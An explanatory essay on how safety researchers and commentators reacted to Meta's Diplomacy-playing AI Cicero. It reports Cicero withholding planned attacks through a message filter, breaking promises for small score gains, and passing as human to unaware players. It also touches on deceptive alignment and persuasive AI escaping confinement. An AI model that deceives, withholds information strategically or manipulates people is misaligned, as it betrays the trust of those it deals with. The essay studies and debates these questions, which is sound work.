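# How AI safety researchers and commentators reacted to Meta's Diplomacy-playing AI Cicero in late 2022

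## What Meta released and how it described it

Cicero is an AI program that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and then decide whether to honour them. Meta announced it on 22 November 2022, the same month OpenAI released ChatGPT. By then Cicero had played 40 games online against people who did not know they were facing a program, and it had beaten most of them. Because Cicero won by negotiating in a game famous for betrayal, AI safety researchers and critics of the AI industry's methods reacted quickly. They argued about whether Cicero was honest, whether Meta should have built it, and what its design implied about how to build AI.

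### The game

In Diplomacy, seven players each control one European power: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. Play starts in 1901 on a map of 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres. A player who controls 18 supply centres wins outright. On each turn a unit can hold, move to a neighbouring region, support another unit, or (if it is a fleet) carry an army across water. There are no dice. When two units contest a region, the one with more support gets it, and if their support is equal, usually neither moves.

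That rule gives players a reason to negotiate. Suppose Austria wants Bulgaria, where Turkey has one army. A single Austrian army can take it only with support, for example from an Italian fleet in the Aegean, so Italy has to decide whether it wants a larger Austria next door.

Before each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs. Then everyone submits orders at the same time, and no one has to submit the orders they promised. Meta wrote in its guide for newcomers that players "can misrepresent their plans and double-deal." Attacking someone who trusted you is called a "stab". The game with private conversation is called full-press Diplomacy, and the game without any communication is called no-press Diplomacy.

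Diplomacy is harder for a computer than chess or Go partly because it has more players. As The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* explained, a program has to consider the strategies of six opponents, who all move at once. The deeper reason is that self-play, where a program trains against itself, is less reliable in Diplomacy. Chess and Go programs get strong this way, and in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, enough self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*, published in *Science*, Meta's Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues pointed out that this guarantee disappears once players can gain by cooperating. Copies of a program can settle on habits that suit each other but confuse other players. The team had seen this in no-press Diplomacy, where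 an agent that was superhuman in two-player versions of the game did badly in games with several humans because it had not learned what human allies expect. Language makes the problem worse, because programs that negotiate only with each other tend to drift into messages that people can't understand.

Meta researcher Noam Brown began the project in 2019 and thought it would take a decade, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* (2022), a news report from the week of the announcement.

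### The forty games

Meta entered Cicero in a league on webDiplomacy.net between 19 August and 13 October 2022. The league played blitz Diplomacy, with five minutes of negotiation per turn, which helped hide the program's mistakes. Games stopped at the end of the in-game year 1908. If nobody had won by then, the players split the score in proportion to the square of the number of supply centres each held, so a player with six centres scored four times as much as a player with three.

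Cicero sent 5,277 messages and faced 82 different people over 72 hours of play. Its average score was 25.8%, and its opponents' was 12.4%, so Meta's "more than double the average" is correct. The comparison slightly overstates Cicero's performance because the seven scores in a game add up to 100%, so every point Cicero took also lowered the average of the other six. An even share would be 14.3%, and Cicero took about 1.8 times that.

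Cicero's rank depends on which players are counted. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, listed every participant's score, and Cicero came 10th of 83. Six of the nine people above it had played only once, so one good game was enough to give them a high average. Cicero was fourth among the 46 participants with more than one game, which is the basis for Meta's "top 10%" figure. Among the 19 with at least five games, it was second, behind someone who averaged 35% over 11 games. Within the league, it also won an eight-game tournament with 21 entrants. This is strong human play but clearly short of superhuman, and Meta claimed only that it was "human-level".

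Hardly any players noticed that Cicero was a machine. Bakhtin and colleagues found no in-game messages in which a player seemed to think they were talking to one. After one game, a player suspected in chat that one of Cicero's accounts was a bot, but nothing came of it. Claes de Graaff, who had played Diplomacy for nearly ten years, finished fifth in a tournament that Cicero won under the name "Franz Broseph". He learned only weeks later that the winner was an AI, according to *How smart are the robots getting*, a New York Times reporter's article in the Khaleej Times. *Human-level Full-Press Diplomacy (some bare facts)*, posted on release day on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, said that the other players "were convinced this was a human player." That is a bit strong, since players with five minutes to negotiate each turn may simply not have thought about it.

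The website told its users, in general terms, that it took part in AI research, but Meta's team did not tell players that a particular game included Cicero until the research was over. The team wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a person, and they expected players to treat a known bot differently. They had evidence for this from an earlier no-press experiment in which players knew that each game included one bot. Brown told Popular Science (*Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world*) that those players "would actively try to figure out who the bot was" in order to eliminate it.

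### One turn from the inside

Cicero is a hybrid system made of separate parts rather than one network trained to do everything. A planner predicts what the other players will do and picks Cicero's moves. A dialogue model turns those plans into messages, and filters then block bad drafts.

The dialogue model has 2.7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. This was small even in 2022, when Meta's own OPT-175B had about 65 times as many. Meta's team started with a model trained on text from the internet and trained it further on games that people had played at webDiplomacy.net. The team had records of 125,261 games, 40,408 of which included conversation, with almost 13 million messages in total. A second network, trained to predict players' moves from their conversations, labelled each message with the moves it seemed to be about. Training on these labels taught the dialogue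 model to write messages that fit a given set of moves. The team labelled only 194 messages by hand, to test the automatic labels, which contained the right orders 97% of the time.

In one example of a turn from the paper, Cicero plays France and is stuck in a fight with England that both would do better to end. It has just proposed that they stop, so that England can deal with Russia and France with Italy.

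The planner starts with predictions from a network trained on human games, which estimates how likely each possible move is, given the board and the conversation so far. False messages can easily mislead a network that relies on imitation alone. In one test position, the network gave a 94% chance that England would ship an army to Norway. The researchers then added a message from Russia thanking England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium. England had not agreed to this, but the network now gave Belgium an 85% chance, presumably because people in the training games rarely sent such thanks unless there had been a deal.

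To correct for this, the planner runs an algorithm called piKL, which assumes that each player *i* tries to maximise

U = u(π, others) − λ · D(π ‖ τ)

Here π is the player's policy, meaning the probability of each possible move, and u is the policy's expected score given what the other players do. τ is the policy predicted by the imitation network, and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far π departs from it. λ sets how heavily that departure is penalized. With a large λ, the algorithm predicts that people will do what people usually do after such a conversation, and with a small λ, it predicts that they will choose the moves with the highest expected score. Cicero uses a range of λ values because it has no certain way to tell which kind of player it faces. The score estimates come from self-play, which the team kept close to human behavior by the same method.

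The planner uses these predictions to form an intent, which consists of the move Cicero currently plans to make and a move for the person it is writing to. For the other player, it picks the move that is best for Cicero among those the player might plausibly make. The dialogue model then drafts messages based on the intent, the board and the chat history. If the intent has Cicero moving into Bulgaria with the other player's help, the draft might be "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

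Cicero discards many draft messages before sending them. Sixteen classifiers check for nonsense, and in the league they rejected 53% of the dialogue model's messages. Another filter removes messages that make the intended move look less likely, and a third estimates how each draft would change the recipient's behaviour. When the stakes are high enough, this third filter drops the worst three of eight drafts. It exists mainly to stop Cicero from telling a player that it is about to attack them, which is one reason people could disagree about Cicero's honesty.

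Then England replies, and the planner computes the intent again, as it does whenever Cicero sends or receives a message. The paper follows three possible answers:

- England agrees to leave the Channel. The planner now gives an 85% chance that it will, withdraws the French fleet as promised and starts to move armies away from the coast.
- England refuses, saying it cannot trust France. The planner puts the chance of an English attack at about 90%, sends the fleet against Edinburgh and keeps the armies where they are.
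- England agrees, but only if France also pulls its armies out of Kiel and Holland. The planner rejects that part as too dangerous. The fleet backs off and the armies stay to defend.

When time runs out, Cicero plays the last intent it computed. It reasons about conversation only in relation to the current turn's moves. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledged that it did not model how a message might affect a relationship over the rest of the game, so Cicero could not plan the long-term deception that good human players are known for.

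Jonathan Gratch, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California who studies negotiation software, called the work impressive but had doubts about how much the talking contributed. Experts had rated roughly a tenth of the messages as inconsistent with the board or with Cicero's plan, and he told the reporter, "That suggests it's saying a lot of crap." The figures in the paper are 12.7% inconsistent with the board and 7.1% with the plan. But the experts were rating unfiltered drafts, in 126 positions chosen because they were interesting, so players probably saw fewer inconsistent messages than Gratch feared.

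His broader doubt has more support. In Meta's simulations, Cicero averaged 32.0% against six programs that imitated human players, and 13.7% when it sent no messages. That gap is not decisive, because the imitators responded to the number of messages and hardly at all to their content. Brown and colleagues warned against relying on such tests for this reason. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), a study of Cicero's play, found that removing some of its ability to communicate did not make it less able to win.

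### Meta's account of it

Meta's headline claims included none of this caution. In its main blog post, *CICERO* (2022), the company announced "a breakthrough toward building AI that has mastered these skills", referring to negotiating, persuading and working with people. It described Diplomacy as "a game about people rather than pieces." On the project page, Meta quoted its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, who called Cicero "a true breakthrough for cooperative AI", and looked forward to agents that would negotiate on people's behalf in the metaverse, the virtual world the company was then building.

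The blog post also claims that players "often favored working with CICERO over other human participants," which is hard to reconcile with the data. The supplement doesn't report whom players preferred, but it does report how often a player gave or received support that matched the move the supported player actually made. Cicero averaged 2.6 of these per game and the humans 3.5. Some players may well have liked Cicero best, but it coordinated with others less than the humans did.

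Most of the argument was about a claim in the paper. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that, although dishonesty is common in Diplomacy, they had reached human-level play by controlling Cicero's dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners." They reasoned that the dialogue model bases its messages on the move Cicero intends to make at that moment. They did not report how many false statements Cicero made in the 40 games. De Graaff told the New York Times that Cicero had lied to him and betrayed him, "like top players frequently do."

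Meta discussed the risks only in section A.3 of the supplement, a single paragraph headed "Manipulation". Brown and colleagues acknowledged there that a conversational agent might learn to nudge people towards its own objective. They argued that any manipulation by Cicero was limited to plans in a board game, but that the same technique could be used to teach someone a skill or to defraud them of money. They called for more research into safeguards, such as methods for detecting machine-written text and laws requiring bots to identify themselves, before anyone deployed such systems in the real world. The next section of the supplement explains why the team had not identified Cicero as a bot.

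Meta published Cicero's code on the day of the announcement. What else it released is less clear. In a newsroom notice, also titled *CICERO* (2022), the company said that it was open-sourcing "the code and models", but its page about the game invited readers to request access to the model. Researchers could apply for the data by submitting a proposal, although the supplement restricts the players' messages to the paper's authors and rules out a public release. The LessWrong summary quoted the offer of code, models and data on the day of the announcement and added "(?!!)".

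## The dispute over whether Cicero was honest

Meta's claim that Cicero was "largely honest" depends on how the team labelled its training messages. People lie in Diplomacy, so a player's eventual moves are a poor guide to what their messages meant. If Germany promised to support an English attack on Belgium and then attacked England, labelling the promise with Germany's actual move would have taught the dialogue model to lie by pairing friendly messages with hostile plans.

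Bakhtin and colleagues avoided this by labelling each message with the moves it would lead to if the sender meant it. They trained the network that produced the labels on human games, after removing the 5% of turns that looked most suspicious. To find those turns, they had another model estimate how likely the next turn was to open with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". Removing them raised the accuracy of the labels from 93% to 97% on the team's small test set, a difference of about eight messages.

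The dialogue model itself trained on almost all of the players' messages, including lies, though at least one commenter on LessWrong thought it had learned only from honest players. Each lie was normally labeled with the move the liar had promised, so it taught the model how someone who really planned that move would talk.

Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in the method. People rarely tell a victim that they are about to attack, so the model had few examples of honest messages to go with a hostile plan. Its drafts were therefore least dependable when it planned to attack the player it was writing to.

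Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's developers, wrote that the team had designed it to "never intentionally backstab". He said that all its messages matched the moves it was planning when it sent them, but that it sometimes changed its plans afterward. His colleague Adam Lerer said the team abandoned deception partly because Cicero was bad at judging how much a lie would hurt later cooperation with the same player.

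Andrew Goff, a three-time Diplomacy world champion who worked on the project, explained it differently. He told Vice that "Cicero performs better when it doesn't lie", and that the best human players also learn that lying is a poor strategy. If Goff is right, a stronger program would still have little reason to lie, but if Lerer's reason was the main one, a planner that could estimate what it would lose by lying might lie whenever it stood to gain more.

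Meta's published simulations don't settle this. Brown and colleagues tested a version whose dialogue model imitated human messages without using the planner, with all filters off. Against the six imitators of human players it averaged 35.5%, slightly more than the normal Cicero. Against six copies of Cicero it scored 14.5%, about an even share. These results don't show that honesty helped, but lying could not have hurt its score much against imitators that mostly ignored the content of messages.

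### Planning to take Belgium

A program can give other players a false impression without telling them anything false. On LessWrong, a commenter called sanxiyn described a case in which Cicero plans to take Belgium from France. Cicero may send France no message, talk about something else, or draft "I will attack Belgium" and have a filter discard the draft. All three can happen, although the supplement contradicts some of the details.

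A separate network, the message scheduler, decides whether Cicero writes to a player or stays silent. According to sanxiyn, it copies people, who often go quiet before they attack. The scheduler did learn from human games, but its only inputs are the board and the conversation, not Cicero's intent. It can therefore copy that silence only when the position or the conversation already looks hostile.

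The team also added rules of its own. In the first two years of the game, Cicero tries to message everyone at the start of each turn. After that, the rules have it message a player if its initial plan has the two of them supporting each other or attacking a common enemy. No such rule covers a player it plans to attack, so allies can count on a message more than targets can.

To explain how Cicero changes the subject, sanxiyn described a "topic model" that chooses which plan to discuss, but Cicero has no such part. Its closest component is a network that predicts which moves people would discuss at that point, which mainly helps choose the move Cicero will suggest to the other player. The dialogue model always receives Cicero's complete planned move, including the attack on Belgium, and can leave out whatever people tend to leave out.

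Bakhtin and colleagues published an example of this, although they used it to show how well intents control the messages. Cicero, playing England, plans to land an army in Norway and move against Russia in the Barents Sea. It tells Germany about both moves but asks Russia only whether an army in Norway would be a problem. When the researchers gave it a different plan, with no move to the Barents Sea, it sent Russia exactly the same question, so Russia could not have learned anything about the attack from that message.

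sanxiyn's numbers for the filter that drops the worst three of eight drafts are correct. It applies when the best and worst drafts differ by at least 0.7 percentage points of expected score, or by a factor of 1.1, and the team set these thresholds so that this would happen about 15% of the time. Cicero then picks one of the other five drafts at random. It is a leaky filter. If five of the eight drafts gave away the attack, at least two of them would survive, and Cicero would have at least a 40% chance of sending one.

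The filter that compares drafts with the intended move should catch outright denials, such as "I won't touch Belgium". In a test on 1,013 messages, it caught 65% of those that contradicted the plan, but there were only 20 such messages. Some false denials presumably got through in the league. Together, the two filters remove many announcements and denials, so France gets small talk or proposals about other parts of the board.

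Goff told Vice that Cicero "learned on its own not to volunteer information" but would usually answer a direct question honestly. The first claim gives the program too much credit, since the team built a filter to keep it from volunteering information. He also said that Cicero did better even when it openly announced its attacks. If so, it is odd that the team kept the filter. In the team's own test, experts who had a preference chose drafts that passed the filter over rejected ones 62% of the time.

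### Promises that Cicero later breaks

Cicero can also make a promise that matches its plan and then change the plan. In a demonstration video, one person plays against six copies of Cicero. The copy playing Austria tells Russia that it will keep Galicia, a region between them, demilitarised. Less than a minute later in the video, it moves an army into Galicia.

The planner gives promises very little weight. When Cicero chooses its own move, it maximises the expected score plus 0.003 times the logarithm of the probability that a person would make that move after the same conversation. If people would be a hundred times less likely to break a certain promise than to keep it, the penalty for breaking it is 0.003 × ln 100, or about 1.4 percentage points of the final score, in a game where the average player gets 14.3%. Cicero will therefore tend to keep a promise when its options are about equally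 good, and break it for a modest gain.

Even the plan behind a message could be out of date. To keep up with blitz games, the team ran a separate machine for the conversation with each player and another for Cicero's orders. A message took 10 to 30 seconds to produce, and a new message from Germany did not interrupt a reply to France, so Cicero could assure France of a plan that Germany had just persuaded it to drop. Cicero also had no rule requiring it to tell France if the plan changed after the message was sent.

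Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argued on LessWrong that the real lesson of Cicero is that honesty, like security and reliability, belongs to a whole system rather than to any one part. Each message may be honest when Cicero sends it, but Cicero will still betray a player who trusts it and moves into a position where betrayal would benefit Cicero. He compared this to human self-deception, in which someone sincerely promises not to steal and later gives in to temptation.

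Gwern also suggested how training might have produced such behaviour. He thought that because the system had learned end to end to estimate its expected score, it could have learned that some statements tend to lead to profitable betrayals. Given two equally honest things to say, it might then favour the one that made a later betrayal possible. He said he was not sure of this, because the planning algorithm is complicated.

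In a post the following month, Erich Grunewald, who worked at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, objected that the end-to-end training did not include the dialogue model. The supplement supports him. Brown and colleagues ran self-play without any conversation because generating messages would have taken too much computation. No sentence could earn a reward during that training, so the score estimates could not reflect which sentences lead to better results. Grunewald still found Gwern's broader point plausible, because Cicero might have learned to be deceptive in how it chooses and discards plans.

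He was probably right to keep that part. Cicero's score estimates come from self-play that stayed close to human moves, and human players betray each other. A position in which France has left Belgium open can therefore score well because Cicero could take Belgium later. Because Cicero suggests whichever plausible French move suits it best, it could propose in good faith that France send its army south, and then find on the next turn that it can take Belgium.

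Gwern's conclusion is better supported than his explanation for it, because the filter on Cicero's draft messages offers another route to the same conclusion. The filter scores drafts by what they would get the other player to do, although it does so during the game rather than in training, and it removes only the worst ones.

Other Diplomacy researchers have tried to prevent agents from changing their plans after making an agreement. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* gave no-press agents a protocol for agreeing on joint moves through binding contracts. Such contracts make agreements trustworthy, but they also remove much of what makes full-press Diplomacy hard.

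### What counts as deception

Much of the disagreement came from using one word for several kinds of behaviour. Cicero lies if it tells France that Belgium is safe while it plans to attack. It is designed not to do this, and when it does, the dialogue model has usually made a mistake. Cicero withholds information if it plans the attack but talks about Norway instead. The team built it to do some of this. Cicero breaks a promise if it says Belgium is safe, plans to leave it alone, and then changes the plan. This happens because Cicero recomputes its intent after every message. In his statement, Lewis fairly answers the charge of lying, but he concedes the broken promises and doesn't address withholding.

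Cicero could also describe its moves accurately but give a false reason for them. In one game that Grunewald noticed, Cicero, playing Turkey, said it would send a fleet into the Black Sea to support a human player's attack on Romania, although it was already supporting that attack from Bulgaria. Grunewald suspected that the fleet was really meant to threaten that player, though Cicero may have just been confused. An intent contains only moves, so it doesn't supply the dialogue model with a true reason for them. Bakhtin and colleagues listed explanations among the things intents could not control well.

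In *AI deception* (2024), a survey in the journal *Patterns*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues defined deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Cicero's sincerity hardly matters under this definition. They named Cicero among the AI systems that had learned to deceive humans.

The filter for revealing messages fits this definition quite well. It discards a true statement because France would act on it, which may leave France believing that Belgium is safe. A single change of mind fits less well, because it need not be systematic. The word "learned" is the weaker part of the charge. Cicero did learn from people what to leave out of a message, but its developers wrote the filter and chose the small weight on keeping promises.

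### Counting broken promises

The best evidence on how often Cicero misled people comes from *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, for which researchers ran 24 new games. People filled 69 of the 168 seats and copies of Cicero filled the rest. The researchers recruited players from Diplomacy forums, paid them at least $70 a game and gave them ten minutes per turn. Unlike the players in Meta's league, these players knew they would face a bot.

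Before each round of negotiation, the players entered the moves they were planning. They marked each message they sent as true, neutral or a lie, and each one they received as true or a lie. The researchers also trained a program to translate messages into a formal notation, to compare the moves a player promised with the moves they made. A mismatch counted as a broken commitment, even if the player had sincerely changed their mind. Persuasion counted as successful if the recipient made a suggested move they had not originally planned.

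| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Success rate of persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 53 (0.8%) | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 (0.6%) | 7.0% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 8.6% |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 21.1% |

Per message, Cicero broke commitments to people about half as often as people broke commitments to each other. This is consistent with the statement in *Human-level Full-Press Diplomacy (some bare facts)*, the LessWrong summary from release day, that Cicero was apparently more honest than most human players. But Cicero also sent about twice as many messages, roughly 205 per seat in each game compared with 107 for a person, so the number of broken commitments per seat in each game was nearly the same, at 1.3 for Cicero and 1.4 for people.

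All these counts are rough. When the researchers checked the detector on about 4,800 messages, only 51% of the broken commitments it flagged were real, and it found 71% of the real ones. If it makes more mistakes with one side's writing style, the comparison could be skewed. It also misses broken alliances when the players did not spell out specific moves. In one game, a person playing Italy agreed to an alliance with Cicero's Turkey and deceived it, but the detector had nothing to flag. Because the detector compares messages with final orders, it cannot distinguish a lie by Cicero from a change of plan.

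The players had the opposite impression. They marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, but only 7.1% of those from other people. They were very poor at spotting lies, however. They marked 162 human messages as lies, but caught only five of the 45 that the senders admitted were lies. Some of the suspicion may have been a reaction to playing a machine. People also lied in 5.3% of their messages to Cicero, compared with 2.0% of their messages to each other.

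The persuasion results are evidence against the idea that Cicero won by manipulating people. It tried to persuade about as often as humans did, in roughly 8% of messages, but its attempts to persuade humans succeeded about half as often as other humans' attempts. It still won 20 of the 24 games. Distrust may explain part of the gap, because players became good at spotting the bot as a game went on. Cicero may well have been more persuasive in Meta's league, where nobody was looking for a bot.

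## The dispute over whether Meta should have built it

Shortly before Meta announced Cicero, Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, asked on Twitter whether everyone could agree not to train AI to superhuman levels at full-press Diplomacy. "Can we please just not?" he added. Cicero was strong but not superhuman. Grunewald, writing the month after the release, thought that a bigger language model and more computing power might produce a superhuman player within a year, though he was less sure that anyone would pay for one.

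One LessWrong reader asked why Diplomacy should worry people more than chess or Go, given that programs were already far better than people at both and Cicero's messages looked tame. A Diplomacy player replied that the game is mostly about getting other people to work with you, and that this skill might help an AI talk its way out of confinement. Another player saw nothing alarming in Cicero's abilities but thought nobody should deliberately train a program to be good at a game of manipulation and backstabbing. Someone else warned that Diplomacy encourages "deceptive alignment", where an AI appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others.

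The warning about deceptive alignment applies better to a possible successor than to Cicero, whose self-play included no conversation. A program that learned to negotiate by trial and error would be rewarded for any deception that helped it win games.

### Gwern's comparison with dangerous biology

Gwern compared Cicero to gain-of-function research, in which biologists give a pathogen new abilities, sometimes dangerous ones, in order to study it. He ranked the project among the worse things AI researchers could be doing and saw few realistic benefits, since nobody needs a program that plays Diplomacy. Meta's publicity described the game as one of building trust, negotiating and cooperating, which Gwern said "left out some relevant verbs". He also said that this was far from the most harmful research and asked readers not to make it personal. He wanted them to conclude that AI researchers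 will not regulate themselves.

Others saw uses for the work. Yoram Bachrach, a DeepMind computer scientist who had worked on Diplomacy but not on Cicero, called the game "an exceptional environment for studying cooperative AI" in the news report from the USC Institute for Creative Technologies. The report mentioned exercise coaches and dispute mediators as possible applications. An AI safety researcher on LessWrong thought the parts of Cicero that explain its current plans could be useful if combined with a planner less focused on winning. That researcher still agreed with Gwern about self-regulation and concluded that the rest of the world would have to regulate how people used such technology.

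Another commenter brought up a case from earlier in 2022, when researchers at the drug-discovery company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals used their software to generate 40,000 possible chemical weapons in six hours to test how someone might misuse it. They wrote that until a conference invited them to speak on the subject, the thought "had never previously struck" them. Meta's team could not say the same, because its own supplement discussed manipulation and fraud. Cicero is therefore better evidence for Gwern's view, although it is only one project, and the team showed some restraint by trying to stop Cicero from lying and by keeping the players' messages private.

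### The torment nexus

Several critics said that Meta had built a "torment nexus". The phrase comes from an internet joke in which a technology company proudly announces that it has created the Torment Nexus from the classic science fiction novel *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*. A popular tweet adapted the joke to a well-known thought experiment by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI that can only talk persuades its keeper to release it. In the tweet, a company announces that it has finally built the AI Yudkowsky had warned about.

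One commenter was puzzled that people worried about Cicero, since nobody worries when a computer opponent in the strategy game Civilization attacks after signing a peace treaty, and Cicero does something similar in a context almost as narrow. The joke also implies that Meta knew the project was a bad idea. According to this commenter, that makes sense only if general AI was about five years away or less, so that work on current programs might shape it. Meta's staff mostly didn't believe this and saw Cicero as a fun technical challenge.

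This is a fair defence against the charge of bad faith, but some critics had a different complaint, which the narrowness of the game doesn't address. One said that the deception itself was neither dangerous nor surprising, but that they were scared by how readily Meta had described the project as "cooperation". To them, this suggested that careless companies would find it easy to justify worse projects.

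Another commenter called the news the most depressing thing they had seen in AI, and confirmed a day or so later that they weren't exaggerating. They acknowledged that the algorithms already existed, but were upset that Meta had presented the result as something to be proud of, with no thought for the implication that "cooperative discourse exists primarily in service of forming alliances to exterminate enemies." Someone replied that it was encouraging to see cooperation win even in such a destructive game. That is less comforting because Meta's simulations did not show that honesty helped Cicero win.

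### Open code and scams

Kentaro Toyama, an AI expert at the University of Michigan, was more worried about what other people would do with the program. In The Washington Post's *Meta's new AI is skilled at a ruthless, power-seeking game*, he warned that criminals could use Cicero's open code to write scam and extortion emails. Someone might also train the language model on leaked diplomatic cables and have it impersonate a diplomat to a foreign government. He thought there was too little regulation to prevent any of this.

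Noam Brown told The Washington Post that Meta had safeguards against toxic and deceptive messages, but he accepted that the concern applied to Cicero and other language models. The safeguards don't help much against the criminals Toyama mentioned, because anyone running their own copy can turn the filters off, as Meta's team did in one of its simulations.

A better reply is that Cicero would make a poor tool for fraud. Its dialogue model writes about moves on a Diplomacy board, and its planner is built to maximise a Diplomacy score. A criminal would have to replace the training data, the notation for plans and the measure of success, and leaked cables would provide only the training data. Using a general chatbot would be much easier. As one reader of Grunewald's post commented, ChatGPT and deepfakes had already increased the risk of deception more than Cicero had.

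LawrenceC, a LessWrong commenter, had made a broader version of this argument when the paper came out. He thought it was a mistake to be more alarmed by Cicero than by progress in general language models. He didn't think the paper introduced any new techniques, and Meta had been working on Diplomacy in public for over a year.

He was mostly right about the techniques. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, several of Cicero's developers had already described how to combine self-play with imitation of human moves. Cicero's main addition was to link messages to plans, which also kept most of its messages honest.

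### Grunewald's three questions

In weighing the reasons for concern, Grunewald asked whether Cicero advanced AI's ability at strategy and tactics, whether it advanced AI's ability to deceive or persuade, and whether it revealed a problem with the culture of laboratories like Meta's. He answered each question with low confidence.

His answer for strategy and tactics was probably not. He guessed that Cicero was better at tactics than at least 90% of tournament players and better at strategy than at least 70%, but he thought Meta had achieved this without new insight, by applying known methods to a game that rewards these skills. He gave the same answer for deception and persuasion, though he had seen less evidence of how good Cicero was at them. He would have been more impressed if Meta had trained the program in a simulated world that included conversation, and he could easily imagine the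 next Diplomacy program being trained that way.

He was undecided about culture. He thought Meta paid too little attention to the risk that AI could destroy humanity, but he had thought so before Cicero, and Meta's interest in Diplomacy was already publicly known. He concluded that the project was about as dangerous as any other AI project of its size, and he did not consider such projects safe.

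The first two answers don't really address Gwern's objection. People who oppose gain-of-function research object to what the researchers are trying to make, whether or not the method is new. Grunewald and Gwern disagree mainly about how much anyone could learn from Meta's willingness to try.

### How the format helped Cicero

In "On the Diplomacy AI", Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who had played a lot of Diplomacy, examined why Cicero won. He relied largely on a demonstration video in which one person plays six copies of Cicero, and argued that the league's rules suited the program unusually well.

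With five minutes per turn, a person has little time to think, let alone write to six others. Mowshowitz thought this mattered because online players judge each other by how much they write. A long message suggests the sender wants an alliance, and a sudden switch to short ones often means a betrayal is coming. Cicero could write detailed messages to everyone throughout the game. The Conversation similarly called Cicero's ability to hold six conversations at once an unfair advantage.

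The time limit caused Cicero some trouble because its plans could change while it was still writing. USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) reports that limiting Cicero's messages hardly changed its score, so talking may have mattered less than Mowshowitz thought.

Mowshowitz thought the fixed ending in 1908 also gave Cicero an advantage, because people are slow to adjust to it. The human player in the video seemed to remember only in 1907 that the game would end soon. One of the researchers who built Cicero replied that the early finish hurt the program, because it was good at endgames. But a reader of the post noticed that several copies of Cicero in the video missed chances to take territory on the final turn, so it is hard to say whom the rule helped.

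One of Mowshowitz's arguments was about revenge. Suppose Germany breaks an alliance with France and takes a supply centre from it. France could spend the rest of the game making sure Germany loses, but this would probably hurt France more than it helped. Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose whatever act will cause the best results from now on, so France should usually not retaliate. But if Germany knows that France reasons this way, it can attack without fear of revenge.

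People often take revenge, and nobody can be sure in advance how far they will go. In a one-off anonymous game, the best approach is to seem vengeful but not retaliate. Cicero's opponents assumed they were playing people and treated it with the usual caution, so it got the benefit of seeming vengeful without having to pretend.

The player in the video, who played Russia, got into serious trouble early on, partly because he broke an agreement with Austria when it didn't answer him and he feared an attack. Around spring 1904 in the game, he began to ask himself what a bot would do. The copies of Cicero sometimes threatened to hand their supply centres to a rival if he attacked them, but the threats were mostly empty. He attacked when it suited him and won the game.

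Brown replied on LessWrong that the video was only a demonstration. The team had built Cicero for anonymous games with a large pool of players, where it could have a "tit-for-tat reputation without having to actually demonstrate it." Cicero always gives a low weight, λ, to human-like moves, but its planner assumes that other players are unsure of λ. Brown said that if players knew which of them was the bot, the team would change this assumption, and Cicero would then vary its moves more and be harder to exploit.

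This largely concedes Mowshowitz's point that Cicero depended on anonymity. Less predictable moves would help, but they wouldn't give other players a reason to fear revenge. Another commenter questioned whether being more vindictive would raise Cicero's score, and compared its behaviour to AlphaGo's endgame moves in Go, which look poor to people but may be the best way to win.

On the day of the release, the blog post *FAIR made an agent capable of playing Diplomacy well at blitz speed* (2022) suggested repeating the test with players who knew about the bot, to see whether they would find its weaknesses or gang up on it. The games in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* came close to that test. If all players had been equally good, copies of Cicero would have won about 14 of the 24 games, given how many seats they held, but they won 20. This is hard to reconcile with Mowshowitz's expectation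 that Cicero would struggle once people knew they were facing it. He may still be right about championship games, where players have much longer to negotiate.

Zvi probably underestimated how well Cicero moved its pieces. His post called the planner "mediocre at tactics and lousy at strategy" and criticised France for fighting over Belgium when it could have shipped an army to Britain. In the comments on his newsletter, a Cicero author who had just come third in the North American championship objected that expert players considered Cicero's tactics extremely strong and its dialogue weaker. The Cicero author consulted another expert, who preferred the attack on Belgium but thought landing in Wales was also reasonable.

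The author also mentioned Diplodocus, a related program that had come first in a 200-game no-press tournament even though the players knew each game included a bot. Mowshowitz, who had played only one tournament game, added the objections to his post and acknowledged that his standard for tactics might have been unfair.

Cicero did not change Mowshowitz's view of AI much, because some parts of the problem had turned out easier than he would have guessed and others harder, and the surprises roughly cancelled out. But he did think worse of Meta. He agreed with Gwern that the main surprise was that the company had funded the research for so long, and added that Meta now looked like "even more of a bad actor than we previously assumed". One of his readers disagreed, preferring that people experiment with such programs while they were still weak enough to learn from safely.

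### What became of the fear of persuasive AI

AI did become very persuasive, but through general chatbots. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, compared models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini with several groups of human persuaders. In most of the 18,978 text conversations, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, talked to a person or an AI for about 14 minutes and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with a chat about something neutral, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

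In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 by about 21 pence.

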